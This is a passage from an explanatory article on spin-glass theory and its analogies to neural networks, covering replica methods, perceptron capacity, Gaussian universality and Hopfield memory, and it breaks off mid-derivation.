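# Statistical-mechanics analogies for deep learning: frozen disorder, cooperating units and signal-to-noise in trained networks

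## Spin glasses and the vocabulary they lend to neural networks

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms favour pointing the same way and others favour pointing opposite ways, with the two kinds of pair mixed at random. The classic examples are gold with a few per cent of iron and copper with a little manganese. The magnetic atoms sit at random places in the host metal, and the distance between two of them determines whether they favour the same direction or opposite ones. Physicists began to model these alloys mathematically in the 1970s using statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the large-scale behaviour of matter from its many small components. Their methods have since been applied to other systems of simple elements with irregular interactions, including artificial neural networks. A trained network combines thousands or millions of simple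 elements through connections of mixed sign and strength, yet it can reliably name the object in a photograph. Researchers have looked to spin-glass theory, among other places, for an explanation.

### Spins, couplings and temperature

A spin is a variable $s_i$ that equals +1 or −1 and represents a tiny magnet pointing up or down. The index $i$ runs from 1 to $N$, the number of spins. A configuration assigns a value to each spin, so $N$ spins have $2^N$ configurations. A coupling $J_{ij}$ is a number assigned to the pair of spins $i$ and $j$. A positive coupling lowers the energy when the two spins agree, a negative coupling lowers it when they differ, and the coupling's magnitude determines by how much.

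In the model that David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick published in 1975, every spin interacts with every other. The energy of a configuration is

$$E(s) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j ,$$

where the condition $i<j$ makes the sum count each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs once. Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, draws each coupling independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. The variance matters. Each spin feels the sum of $N-1$ influences of random sign, each of typical size $1/\sqrt{N}$. Most of them cancel, and what remains is of order one however large the system. The total energy then grows in proportion to $N$, as it does in a real block of metal.

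Temperature, written $T$, sets how much random agitation competes with the energy. At equilibrium the system visits each configuration with a probability given by the Boltzmann distribution,

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-E(s)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s} e^{-E(s)/T} ,$$

in units that make Boltzmann's constant equal to 1. The normalising sum $Z$ is the partition function. At high temperature all configurations are about equally likely, while at low temperature the probability gathers on those of lowest energy. From $Z$ follows the free energy, $-T\log Z$, which balances the energy of the typical configurations against their number. Most large-scale properties of the material can be computed from it.

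### Frustration in a triangle

Three spins are enough to show how a spin glass differs from an ordinary magnet. Let $J_{12}=J_{23}=+1$ and $J_{13}=-1$, so that the energy is $E=-(s_1s_2+s_2s_3-s_1s_3)$. Flipping all three spins at once leaves every product unchanged, so the eight configurations fall into four pairs of equal energy.

| Configuration and its mirror image | $s_1s_2$ | $s_2s_3$ | $s_1s_3$ | Energy | Violated coupling |
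|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + and − − − | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | $J_{13}$ |
| + + − and − − + | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | $J_{23}$ |
| − + + and + − − | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | $J_{12}$ |
| + − + and − + − | −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | all three |

No configuration satisfies all three couplings. One that did would have an energy of −3, which two configurations reach when all three couplings are positive. Here the lowest energy is −1, and six configurations share it. At temperature 1, each of the six has a probability of 16.6 per cent, and each of the other two has 0.3 per cent.

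Physicists call this conflict frustration. By the general test in Castellani and Cavagna's *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, a closed loop is frustrated when the product of its couplings is negative. If the couplings have random signs, about half of all triangles are frustrated. A Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with only 100 spins has 161,700 triangles, so about 81,000 are frustrated, and the triangles share spins and couplings.

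In *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula*, Mourrat (2025) describes the task in social terms. A host who knows how much each person likes each of the others must divide $N$ people into two groups to maximize total satisfaction. This problem is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every instance in a time growing only as a power of $N$. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best score is also NP-hard. Lowering the energy one spin at a time can also fail, because the descent can stop at a configuration that no single flip improves but that is still far from the best. Spin-glass theory therefore studies what is typical when the couplings are random, rather than the worst case.

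### Averages over frozen randomness

Steinberg, Adomaityte and colleagues point out in *Replica method for computational problems with randomness* that the spins in the alloy flip far faster than the atoms move, so the couplings can be treated as constants. Random quantities that stay fixed while the other variables change are called quenched disorder. Drawing all the couplings at random once defines a sample, the equivalent of one piece of metal. The spins in that sample then fluctuate according to the Boltzmann distribution. Angle brackets, as in $\langle s_i\rangle$, denote the thermal average over the spins, and a bar denotes the average over samples.

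The order of the two averages makes a difference. The free energy per spin of a typical sample comes from averaging the logarithm of $Z$, and this is the quenched average. Averaging $Z$ and then taking the logarithm is much easier and gives the annealed average:

$$f_{\text{quenched}} = -\frac{T}{N}\,\overline{\log Z}, \qquad f_{\text{annealed}} = -\frac{T}{N}\,\log \overline{Z} .$$

Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, use an invented example to show how much the quenched and annealed averages can differ. Suppose $Z$ equals $e^{-N/T}$ in a fraction $1/N$ of samples and $e^{-2N/T}$ in all the others. The free energy per spin is then 1 in the rare samples and 2 in the common ones. With $N=100$ and $T=1$, the quenched average is 1.99, close to the value in almost any sample, while the annealed average is 1.05. The rare samples make up one per cent of the cases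 but dominate $\overline{Z}$ because their partition function is larger by a factor of $e^{100}$. As $N$ grows, the quenched average tends to 2 and the annealed average to 1. The annealed value cannot exceed the quenched one, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The annealed average is the right quantity when the couplings change as fast as the spins do, and in some models it also agrees with the quenched value at high temperature.

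Averaging over samples is useful because some properties are self-averaging, meaning that as $N$ grows, their value in almost every sample approaches one number that depends only on the statistics of the couplings. The energy per spin is one such property, and its differences between samples shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Other properties, such as the configuration of lowest energy, vary from sample to sample. In practice, Mézard notes, two pieces of copper with one per cent of manganese have the same magnetic susceptibility (the strength of their response to a small magnetic field), although their atoms are arranged differently.

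Phase transitions, too, are exactly defined only in the limit of infinitely many spins. A phase transition is an abrupt change of behaviour as the temperature, or some other parameter, passes a critical value. Mathematically, it is a point where the free energy per spin stops being a smooth (strictly, an analytic) function of that parameter. Zdeborová and Krzakala stress that a finite system has no such point, because the logarithm of a finite sum of exponentials is always smooth. This makes little practical difference for a magnet with $10^{23}$ atoms, where fluctuations of relative size $1/\sqrt{N}$ amount to about three parts in a million million. By the same rule, a network layer with 1,000 units would show fluctuations of about 3 per cent, so a sharp threshold derived for infinite size can appear in a network only as a more or less steep slope.

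### Order parameters and the overlap

An order parameter is a single number, averaged over all units, that tells one large-scale state from another. For an ordinary magnet it is the magnetisation,

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \langle s_i\rangle ,$$

which is zero at high temperature and becomes positive or negative when most spins line up on cooling. In a spin glass $m$ fails to register anything. Each spin does acquire a preferred direction below the freezing temperature, but about as many spins prefer up as down, and the sum cancels. Samuel Edwards and Philip Anderson solved this in 1975 by squaring before summing:

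$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \langle s_i\rangle^2 .$$

If half of 1,000 spins point up 90 per cent of the time and the other half point down 90 per cent of the time, each thermal average is +0.8 or −0.8, so $m=0$ and $q=0.64$. At high temperature, where every spin spends equal time up and down, both $m$ and $q$ are zero.

Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so an average over all configurations gives $\langle s_i\rangle=0$ at any temperature. Physicists therefore take these averages within one state, a region of configurations that a very large system does not leave once it is inside. An ordinary magnet at low temperature has two states, mostly up and mostly down, and a weak magnetic field can select either one. For a spin glass, nobody knows in advance which pattern of fields would select a given state.

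The remedy is to compare the system with itself. A replica is a copy with exactly the same couplings and its own set of spins. The overlap of two replicas $a$ and $b$ is

$$q_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i^{a} s_i^{b} ,$$

which is 1 for identical configurations, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for mirror images. Two configurations of 1,000 spins that agree in 900 places have an overlap of 0.8. When both replicas sit in the same state, their overlap equals the Edwards-Anderson $q$, and measuring it requires no prior knowledge of the frozen pattern.

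### The replica method and replica symmetry breaking

The quenched average requires the mean of $\log Z$, which is hard to calculate directly. The mean of $Z^n$ is easier for a whole number $n$, because $Z^n$ is the partition function of $n$ replicas taken together. The replica method calculates this mean for whole $n$, assumes the resulting formula holds for any $n$, and takes $n$ to zero, where $(Z^n-1)/n$ approaches $\log Z$. Parisi (2023), in *Nobel Lecture*, calls it an "outrageous trick", since a fractional number of replicas has no meaning.

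The replicas start out independent, but averaging over the couplings introduces interactions between them. Steinberg and colleagues explain this by the energy landscape the replicas share. If it has one deep valley, all replicas end up there and resemble one another, whereas in a flat landscape they have nothing in common. The interactions therefore preserve information about the landscape, even though it no longer appears explicitly in the averaged formula, and the overlaps between replicas become the unknowns of the problem.

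Sherrington and Kirkpatrick made the natural assumption that every pair of replicas has the same overlap. At zero temperature their solution gave an entropy of −0.16 per spin. Entropy here is the logarithm of a number of configurations and cannot be negative, so they noted that something was wrong. Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless later showed that the assumption of equal overlaps caused the error. In 1979 Parisi divided the replicas into groups, with one overlap within a group and another between groups, which brought the entropy to −0.01. Subdividing the groups infinitely many times brought it to zero.

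Parisi found the physical meaning of replica symmetry breaking a few years later. Copies of one disordered system settle into many different states, so their overlaps take many values. In principle, these values can be found by running two copies with the same couplings, recording their overlap, and repeating this many times. Apart from the doubling due to mirror images, one value means that replica symmetry holds, two mean one-step breaking, and the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model at low temperature has a continuous range. That model's states form a family tree in which the overlap of two states depends on how far back their branches meet. The distribution of overlaps also differs from sample to sample however large the system is, which makes it an exception to self-averaging.

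Francesco Guerra and Michel Talagrand proved Parisi's formula for the free energy in 2003 without using the step from whole $n$ to zero, which still has no rigorous justification. Their proof does not carry over to every related model. Mourrat describes one with two layers of spins and couplings only between the layers, the arrangement closest to a neural network. The obvious extensions of Parisi's formula give wrong answers for this model, and its free energy was still unknown in October 2025. Progress has been quick since then. *Free energy of the Hopfield model* (2026) lists several classes of models whose limiting free energy mathematicians have now identified, and adds the memory network that John Hopfield proposed in 1982. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra assisted with one proof that the limit exists.

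### What a neural network is

A feedforward network is a sequence of layers made up of units. Each unit outputs one number. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The first layer holds the input, such as the pixels of an image. In a classifier, the last layer has one unit for each possible label. The summed input to such a unit is its output field, and the label with the largest field is the prediction. Networks for images often contain filters, which are small sets of shared weights that slide over the image, together with the outputs they produce. Transformers, the design behind large language models, contain attention heads, which are parallel parts of a layer that mix information between positions in the input, such as the words of a sentence.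 The loss measures the network's errors on a set of training examples, for instance as the sum of squared differences between desired and actual outputs. Training reduces the loss by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples, adjusts every weight slightly in the downhill direction, and repeats with another batch. A network generalises well if it performs well on inputs not used in training, which is measured on a separate set of examples.

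### From the alloys to two Nobel prizes

In 1975, a few years after experiments on gold-iron alloys had shown a sharp peak in magnetic susceptibility, Edwards and Anderson published their model, which couples only neighbouring spins on a lattice. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model followed in the same year. William Little had proposed a network of two-valued neurons as a model of memory in 1974, and in 1982 Hopfield gave such a network an energy of the spin-glass form, with couplings built from the patterns it was to store. Stored patterns are configurations of low energy, and the network can recover one from a damaged version as its units update and the energy falls, up to a limit set by interference from the other patterns. In 1985 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues developed the design into the Boltzmann machine, whose units switch at random with Boltzmann probabilities and whose couplings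 are trained to reproduce the statistics of a set of examples. Elizabeth Gardner applied the same statistical physics to the weights of the perceptron, a network without hidden layers. Parisi received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on disorder and fluctuations. The 2024 prize went to Hopfield and Hinton, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) explains Hopfield's network through the energy of a system of spins.

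### What makes the analogy testable

To show that a modern network behaves like a spin glass, the analogy first needs a mapping that states which quantity in the network corresponds to each quantity in the magnet. Shared ancestry is not enough. In *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks*, Pei (2025) maps spins to units, the interactions between spins to weights, and the energy to the loss. Pei puts a question mark beside the order parameter and adds that only simplified networks have an established link to spin glasses. Steinberg and colleagues instead treat the weights as the moving variables and the training data as the frozen ones. Both choices can be useful, but they lead to different calculations, and a result obtained under one does not transfer to the other.

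The mapping must then yield a prediction that could fail. Replica symmetry breaking did so for magnets. If a spin glass has many states, its susceptibility should depend on whether it is cooled before or after a weak field is applied. A sample cooled first stays in its current state when the field is applied and responds weakly. A sample cooled in the field can settle into the state that best fits the field, so it responds more strongly. Without replica symmetry breaking, the calculated responses are the same at every temperature. Experiments found that they were equal above the freezing temperature and different below it, which Parisi regards as fairly conclusive support. The support is incomplete because the infinite-range theory may not apply in detail to a material whose atoms interact mainly with their neighbors, but a different result would have counted against the theory. A claim that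 a trained network is glassy, or that its units cooperate like spins, likewise needs a quantity that can be measured in the network and a value of that quantity that would show the claim to be wrong.

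## Which quantities are frozen and which move

"Quenched disorder" in a neural network can mean frozen training examples, with the weights acting as the spins, or frozen weights, with either the unit states or the input acting as the spins. The same network can therefore be modeled as three different physical systems.

| Frozen | Moving | Energy | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Weights | Training loss | How many examples can the network fit? |
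| Weights | States of the units | Sum over pairs of connected units | Which stored patterns can the network recall? |
| Weights | Input | Output of the network | Which inputs produce extreme outputs? |

For the same network, the loss can be a smooth function of the weights while the output is a rugged function of the input.

### Frozen examples, moving weights

In Mézard's general form of Gardner's approach, a set of weights $W$ has a probability proportional to $P_0(W)\,e^{-L(W)/T}$, where $L$ is the training loss and $P_0$ expresses any prior restriction on the weights. The temperature $T$ is an auxiliary device, and training corresponds to lowering it to search for the lowest-energy configuration of a disordered system.

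Gardner studied the perceptron, which has $N$ inputs and one output unit. For an input $\xi$ it computes the field $h = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i w_i \xi_i$ and outputs the sign of $h$. The training set consists of $P$ random inputs $\xi^\mu$ with random labels $y^\mu=\pm1$. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes a sign, so Gardner fixed their overall size by requiring $\sum_i w_i^2 = N$. The allowed weight vectors then form a sphere. The perceptron fits example $\mu$ if $y^\mu h^\mu \ge \kappa$, where the margin $\kappa \ge 0$ is a safety distance from the decision boundary. The Gardner volume is the fraction of the sphere that fits all the examples at once:

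$$V = \frac{\int dw\;\delta\!\left(\sum_i w_i^2 - N\right)\prod_{\mu=1}^{P}\Theta\!\left(y^\mu h^\mu-\kappa\right)}{\int dw\;\delta\!\left(\sum_i w_i^2 - N\right)} .$$

The function $\Theta$ equals 1 if its argument is zero or positive and 0 otherwise, and the delta function restricts the integral to the sphere. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) describes this as the step away from Hopfield's approach, with the weights replacing the states of the units as the statistical variables.

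The volume $V$ corresponds to the partition function, and the choice between quenched and annealed averages matters here too. At zero margin, every weight vector agrees with exactly one of the $2^P$ possible labelings, so the average of $V$ over random labels is $2^{-P}$. This average is positive for every $P$, so it does not reveal a limit on $P$, even though most labelings leave no volume when $P$ is large. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) attributes the discrepancy to $V$ being a product of many random factors, because the mean of such a product can differ greatly from its most probable value. Gardner therefore averaged $\log V$ with the replica method.

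The replicas are now weight vectors that fit the same examples, and their overlap is $q=\frac1N\sum_i w_i^a w_i^b$. Without any examples, two random weight vectors have an overlap near 0. Each new example removes part of the remaining volume, the surviving vectors resemble one another more, and $q$ reaches 1 when the volume has shrunk to a point. Setting $q=1$ gives the capacity, the largest ratio $P/N$ at which solutions typically exist:

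$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}\frac{dt}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-t^2/2}\,(t+\kappa)^2\right]^{-1}.$$

For $\kappa=0$ the integral is 1/2 and the capacity is 2, so a perceptron with 1,000 inputs can fit about 2,000 random examples. A margin of 1, as large as the typical field, lowers the capacity to 0.52. According to *Pattern capacity of a single quantum perceptron* (2021), the volume shrinks exponentially with $N$ below the capacity and faster than exponentially above it. The quantity $\frac1N\log V$ is self-averaging, so the threshold does not depend on which random examples were drawn. *Another look at the Gardner problem* (2013) notes that mathematicians later confirmed the formula without replicas.

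Thomas Cover had already obtained the value 2 in 1965 by counting labelings. With two inputs, the examples are points in a plane and the decision boundary is a line through the origin. As the weight vector makes one full turn, the boundary passes over each point twice, and each passage changes one label. A perceptron can therefore produce $2P$ labelings: all 4 for two points, 6 of 8 for three, and 8 of 16 for four. For $N$ inputs in general position, the fraction of labelings it can produce is

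$$2^{\,1-P}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k},$$

which equals 1 up to $P=N$ and exactly one half at $P=2N$. A perceptron with 100 inputs can fit 93 per cent of the labelings of 180 examples and 9 per cent of those of 220. With ten times as many inputs and examples, it can fit all but about one labeling in a million below the threshold and only about one in 100,000 above it. The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinite size, as with phase transitions in magnets.

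Frozen random examples can produce either a simple training problem or a glassy one, depending on the values the weights may take. Mézard describes the problem as convex when the weights are continuous and lie on a sphere, so the landscape is simple. If each weight must be +1 or −1, the capacity for random labels falls to 0.83 and replica symmetry breaks. Typical solutions near that capacity are isolated points, but exponentially rare regions contain many neighbouring solutions that are easy to find.

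Gardner's capacity concerns whether suitable weights exist, not whether a training method can find them. It also does not measure generalisation, because random labels contain no rule that applies to new inputs. Later calculations extended Gardner's method to committee machines, networks whose output is the majority vote of several hidden units.

### Frozen weights, moving units

Hopfield's memory network has frozen weights and moving units. In the version that Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Partial annealing and pattern decorrelation in associative neural networks*, take as their starting point, $K$ random patterns $\xi^\mu$ of $N$ signs each determine the couplings,

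$$J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu ,$$

and the energy has the spin-glass form. The order parameter for recall is the overlap between the current state of the units and a stored pattern.

These couplings are random but not independent. In a network with 1,000 units and 50 patterns, 50,000 random signs determine 499,500 couplings. This dependence makes memory possible because it gives the stored patterns low energy. A Sherrington-Kirkpatrick magnet also has low-energy states, but nobody chose them in advance.

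Applying this picture to a feedforward network requires additional assumptions. The input and the weights determine the output of every unit, so the units don't fluctuate. The connections also run in one direction, while a pairwise energy needs $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$. Treating the units as spins therefore requires choosing an energy and a temperature, and studies that turn trained networks into spin systems differ in how they choose them.

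### Frozen weights, moving input

Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, keep the weights frozen and let the input move. "Hamiltonian" is the physicists' word for an energy function. Physical Review E published the work in January 2026. The weights are independent normal random numbers, as they are before training, and the network's single output $H(x)$ serves as the energy of the input $x$. Inputs have the probability density

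$$p(x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2-\beta H(x)\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta=0$ the input is pure random noise. As $\beta$ grows, the distribution concentrates on inputs that produce large negative outputs.

Such extreme inputs matter in practice for understanding adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that radically change the prediction. Researchers also search for the input that activates a unit most strongly to find out what the unit has learned, and a random network provides a baseline for the results.

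A network with no hidden layer, whose output is $\sum_i h_i x_i$ with random $h_i$, shows why the calculation requires replicas. The quenched average of $\log Z$ per input is $\beta^2/2$, while the annealed value is $-\frac12\log(1-\beta^2)$. At $\beta=0.8$ these are 0.32 and 0.51, and at $\beta=1$ the annealed value is infinite.

Two replicas are two inputs drawn independently for the same frozen network, and Winer and Hanin calculate their overlap at every layer. All pairs have the same overlap if one valley of $H$ dominates. This also happens if the probability spreads over exponentially many valleys, because two inputs then almost never fall in the same valley. Replica symmetry breaks only between these extremes, when a few valleys hold most of the probability.

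The result depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input. With one hidden layer of infinite width and a sine activation, there is a single overlap up to about $\beta=4.5$. Above that, the overlaps appear to take a continuous range of values, which physicists call full replica symmetry breaking and which also occurs in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. Shallow networks with the S-shaped tanh function, or with ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, remained replica symmetric at every temperature that Winer and Hanin tried. The tanh networks were replica symmetric even though they have several local minima, one of which dominates.

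The evidence for broken symmetry is numerical. Winer and Hanin solved their equations by sweeping repeatedly from the first layer to the last and back. This procedure cannot break the symmetry on its own, so they started with a slight asymmetry and checked whether it grew. They also compared the calculated energies of tanh networks with samples from 50 random networks of width 200 and found strong agreement. They did not make this comparison in the glassy phase of the sine networks, where sampling is hard. Still, the contrast between activation functions shows that frozen random weights do not by themselves make a network glassy.

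Winer and Hanin also point out a conflict between Parisi's solution and trained language models. The states in Parisi's solution form a tree, and of the three distances between any three states, none can exceed the larger of the other two. In trained models, the internal representations of "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form something close to a parallelogram, and no parallelogram satisfies this rule. For example, a rectangle with sides 3 and 4 has a diagonal of 5. The known forms of random disorder may therefore be a poor guide to what training produces.

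### Disorder with structure

Gardner treats the examples as random and independent, and Winer and Hanin treat the weights the same way. Neither assumption holds in practice. Training adjusts every weight using the same examples, so the final weights are correlated with the data and with each other. The examples are also structured, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness and a photograph of a face contains two eyes.

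Mézard argues that this calls for a new chapter of spin-glass theory. He starts from two things engineers observe that the theory would not suggest. Stochastic gradient descent finds good weights for networks with billions of parameters, which would be surprising if the landscape were as rough as a spin glass's. Larger networks also tend to generalise better, although one would expect them to overfit, that is, to fit the training examples well but new ones poorly. Mézard names the architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data as possible explanations, and concentrates on the data.

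One kind of structure is low effective dimension. If $P$ points fill a space of $D$ dimensions, the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as $P^{-1/D}$, so measured distances give an estimate of $D$. The handwritten digits in MNIST have 784 pixels each but an effective dimension of about 15, with about 7 for the digit 1 and 13 for the digit 8. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, has 1,024 pixel values per image in the version Mézard cites and an effective dimension of about 35. Halving the distance between neighbours takes about 33,000 times as many images in 15 dimensions, but would take $2^{784}$ times as many if the images filled all 784.

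Pixels and words are also correlated. The pair correlations between pixels follow a power law instead of the pattern expected from independent inputs, and how a sentence continues may depend on a word many pages earlier. Images and texts are hierarchical too. A photograph of a lecture hall contains students, the students have heads, and the heads have eyes.

Structure in the data makes it harder to define a sample. A piece of alloy is one of many samples from the same distribution, whereas CIFAR-10 is a single collection drawn from an unknown distribution of photographs. A theory fitted to this one collection might apply to nothing else, so Mézard looks for artificial distributions that keep the essential features and remain solvable. These may be hard to find, since nobody has exactly solved even the Edwards-Anderson model, whose only added structure is its lattice.

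An early attempt is the hidden manifold model that Goldt, Mézard and colleagues proposed in 2020. It generates each input from a small number $D$ of random hidden variables $s_r$ through

$$\xi_i=g\!\left(\sum_{r=1}^{D}F_{ir}\,s_r\right),$$

where the matrix $F$ and the nonlinear function $g$ are fixed. The inputs then occupy a curved surface of low dimension, as images seem to. If the entries of $F$ are well balanced, however, the summed inputs to the network's hidden units follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. This makes the model solvable with the traditional methods, but Mézard points out that it also limits the model, which turns out to be equivalent to a form of Gaussian data.

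### When Gaussian data reproduce real learning curves

The equivalence suggests a different reply to Mézard, that most of the structure in real data may have no effect on the learning curve (the error as a function of the number of examples). This idea is called Gaussian universality. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) defines it to mean that certain non-Gaussian inputs can be replaced with Gaussian ones that have the same mean and covariance (the table of pair correlations) without appreciably changing the learning curve in high dimensions. The intuition comes from the central limit theorem. A perceptron responds to an input only through a weighted sum of many components, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution whatever the distributions of the components.

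In a variant of Gardner's problem, the examples come in pairs of nearly identical inputs, but this structure doesn't change the capacity if the labels are random. When the two inputs in each pair have opposite labels, the decision boundary must pass almost exactly through both, which uses up one dimension of the weights per pair. The remaining $N-P/2$ dimensions must then fit $P/2$ examples. Setting $P/2=2(N-P/2)$ gives a capacity of 4/3, the limit that *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* derives. When the inputs in each pair share a label, the pair counts as one example and the capacity is 4. Random labels make both kinds of pair equally common, so the inverse capacities, 3/4 and 1/4, average to 1/2. The capacity is therefore 2, the same as without pairing.

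Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, found the same insensitivity with real images. They gave random labels to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), passed the images through standard fixed transformations, and trained linear classifiers on the result. The training loss was indistinguishable from the prediction for Gaussian data with the same covariance. When the penalty on large weights was negligible, the loss did not depend on the covariance either. For the squared loss, with $\alpha$ examples per input dimension, the training loss in this case is zero up to $\alpha=1$ and $\frac12(1-1/\alpha)$ beyond it. They proved the agreement for mixtures of Gaussian clouds, though for most losses the proof requires all the clouds to have the same shape. These results support Gardner's approach, but only for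 training on random labels.

When labels are informative, whether a single Gaussian can replace the data depends on how the labels relate to the data's structure. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) took inputs from several Gaussian clusters and generated the labels with a "teacher", a fixed weight vector that the trained model had to imitate. One Gaussian suffices if the teacher vector is unrelated to the positions of the clusters and all clusters have the same covariance. For two round clusters and the squared loss, they showed that the error is exactly the Gaussian value multiplied by $1-\pi^2A$, where $\pi$ measures the alignment between the teacher and the cluster centres, and $A$ depends on the amount of data, the noise and the penalty on large weights. Even a small alignment visibly changed the error in their simulations, although the difference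 disappeared as the penalty went to zero when there were more examples than input dimensions.

Pesce and colleagues then used random teachers to label real images. After a random transformation of the images, the Gaussian theory predicted both training and test errors well. On untransformed CIFAR-10 images, it still predicted the training error, but the test error deviated clearly from the prediction, presumably because the clusters in real images differ in shape.

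Unlike labels from a random teacher, a real label such as "cat" depends on the features that distinguish one cluster of photographs from another. In *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) found that the Gaussian model works for ridge regression, a linear fit with squared loss, because its errors depend on the data only through covariances. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the measured learning curve on CIFAR-10 with real labels differed clearly from the Gaussian prediction. The theory did match the results for artificial CIFAR-10-style images labelled by a teacher.

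Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, explain where the failure arises. For a trained linear model with weights $\hat\theta$, they show that the output field for a new input $x$ behaves like

$$\hat\theta^{\top}x\;\approx\;\mu^{\top}x+\sigma z ,$$

where $\mu$ is the weight vector averaged over possible training sets and $z$ is an independent standard normal variable. The second term comes from the accidents of the particular training set and is always Gaussian. The first term contains what the model learned, and it is Gaussian only if the data are Gaussian along the direction $\mu$. Training tends to turn $\mu$ towards the directions that separate the classes, which are the directions in which real data are least likely to look Gaussian. On a two-class MNIST task, the Gaussian prediction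 of the test performance did not match the measurements. With squared loss the error can match even when the field is not Gaussian, in line with the ridge regression results. The derivation relies on a conjectured extension of a theorem about Gaussian matrices, and it covers linear models with a convex loss, so deep networks lie outside it.

Other recent work also narrows the scope of universality, and the evidence on structured data favours Mézard. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) shows that the equivalence fails even for the simplest Gaussian inputs passed through a fixed random layer, once the problem grows faster than linearly with the number of inputs. Pesce and colleagues report that universality survives a few training steps on a random first layer but fails after many. Deep networks owe much of their success to training their early layers, so the Gaussian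 shortcut is weakest where a theory is most needed.

### Couplings that move slowly

The word "frozen" is also open to challenge, since weights change during training. Partial annealing, which Viktor Dotsenko, Silvio Franz and Mézard introduced in 1994, covers the range between frozen couplings and couplings that move as fast as the spins. Albanese and colleagues apply it to the Hopfield network. The units move quickly at temperature $T$ and reach equilibrium, while the stored patterns, and with them the couplings, move slowly at a second temperature $T'$. The energy that governs the patterns is the free energy of the units, $-T\log Z$. The Boltzmann factor of a set of patterns is therefore

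$$e^{-(-T\log Z)/T'}=Z^{\,n},\qquad n=\frac{T}{T'} .$$

The number of replicas $n$, a formal device in the replica method, becomes a ratio of two temperatures. As the patterns' temperature $T'$ goes to infinity, $n$ goes to 0, the units stop influencing the patterns, and the ordinary quenched theory applies. At $n=1$ the two temperatures are equal and the annealed theory applies.

Negative values of $n$ correspond to a negative temperature for the patterns, which makes arrangements with a high free energy more likely. In a simulation with 500 units, 100 patterns and $n=-1$, two patterns that started with an overlap of 0.85 lost most of that overlap. With $n=+1$, patterns that started out unrelated became correlated. Less similar patterns interfere less with one another, and the calculated storage limit at zero temperature rises to one pattern per unit as $n$ becomes more negative, compared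 with about 0.14 in the standard network.

The procedure also helped with patterns in which 90 per cent of the entries were +1. The standard network could not single out any one of them and settled near their average. After partial annealing with negative $n$, the network retrieved individual patterns, but in altered form, so it gained reliable recall by changing the patterns it stored. The simulation relied on an approximation, because an exact one would require a sum over all $2^{500}$ states of the units at every step. The calculation assumes replica symmetry without testing its stability.

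Partial annealing shows how couplings can adapt to the units and become correlated or decorrelated as a result, but it differs considerably from the training of a modern network. The slow variables respond to the free energy of the units instead of to errors on labelled examples. The theory also describes the equilibrium that the patterns reach, whereas training usually stops well before any equilibrium.

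## How a signal emerges from many noisy units

The standard Hopfield network can store only about 0.14 random patterns per unit because the patterns interfere with one another. Every unit receives input from all the others through weights that store all the patterns together. The part of this input that favours the pattern to be recalled is the signal. The rest is crosstalk, which is noise from the other stored patterns. The signal-to-noise ratio determines whether the unit takes the right value.

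### Signal and crosstalk in a Hopfield network

The couplings are $J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_\mu \xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu$, as before, except that $P$ now stands for the number of stored patterns and no unit has a coupling to itself. The summed input to unit $i$ is its field, $h_i=\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j$. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged version of it and sets one unit at a time to the sign of its field.

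Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, proves that this process eventually stops. Flipping unit $i$ changes the energy by $2s_ih_i$, where $s_i$ is the value before the flip, and this is negative whenever the unit disagrees with its field. Every flip therefore lowers the energy, and since there are finitely many configurations, the flips must end. The proof requires symmetric couplings and one update at a time. If two units with a coupling of −1 both start at +1 and update simultaneously, they both switch to −1, then back to +1, and never settle.

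Suppose the network is exactly in pattern 1. Inserting the couplings into the field and multiplying by the correct value $\xi_i^1$ gives

$$\xi_i^1h_i=\frac{N-1}{N}+\frac1N\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{\mu=2}^{P}\xi_i^1\,\xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu\,\xi_j^1 .$$

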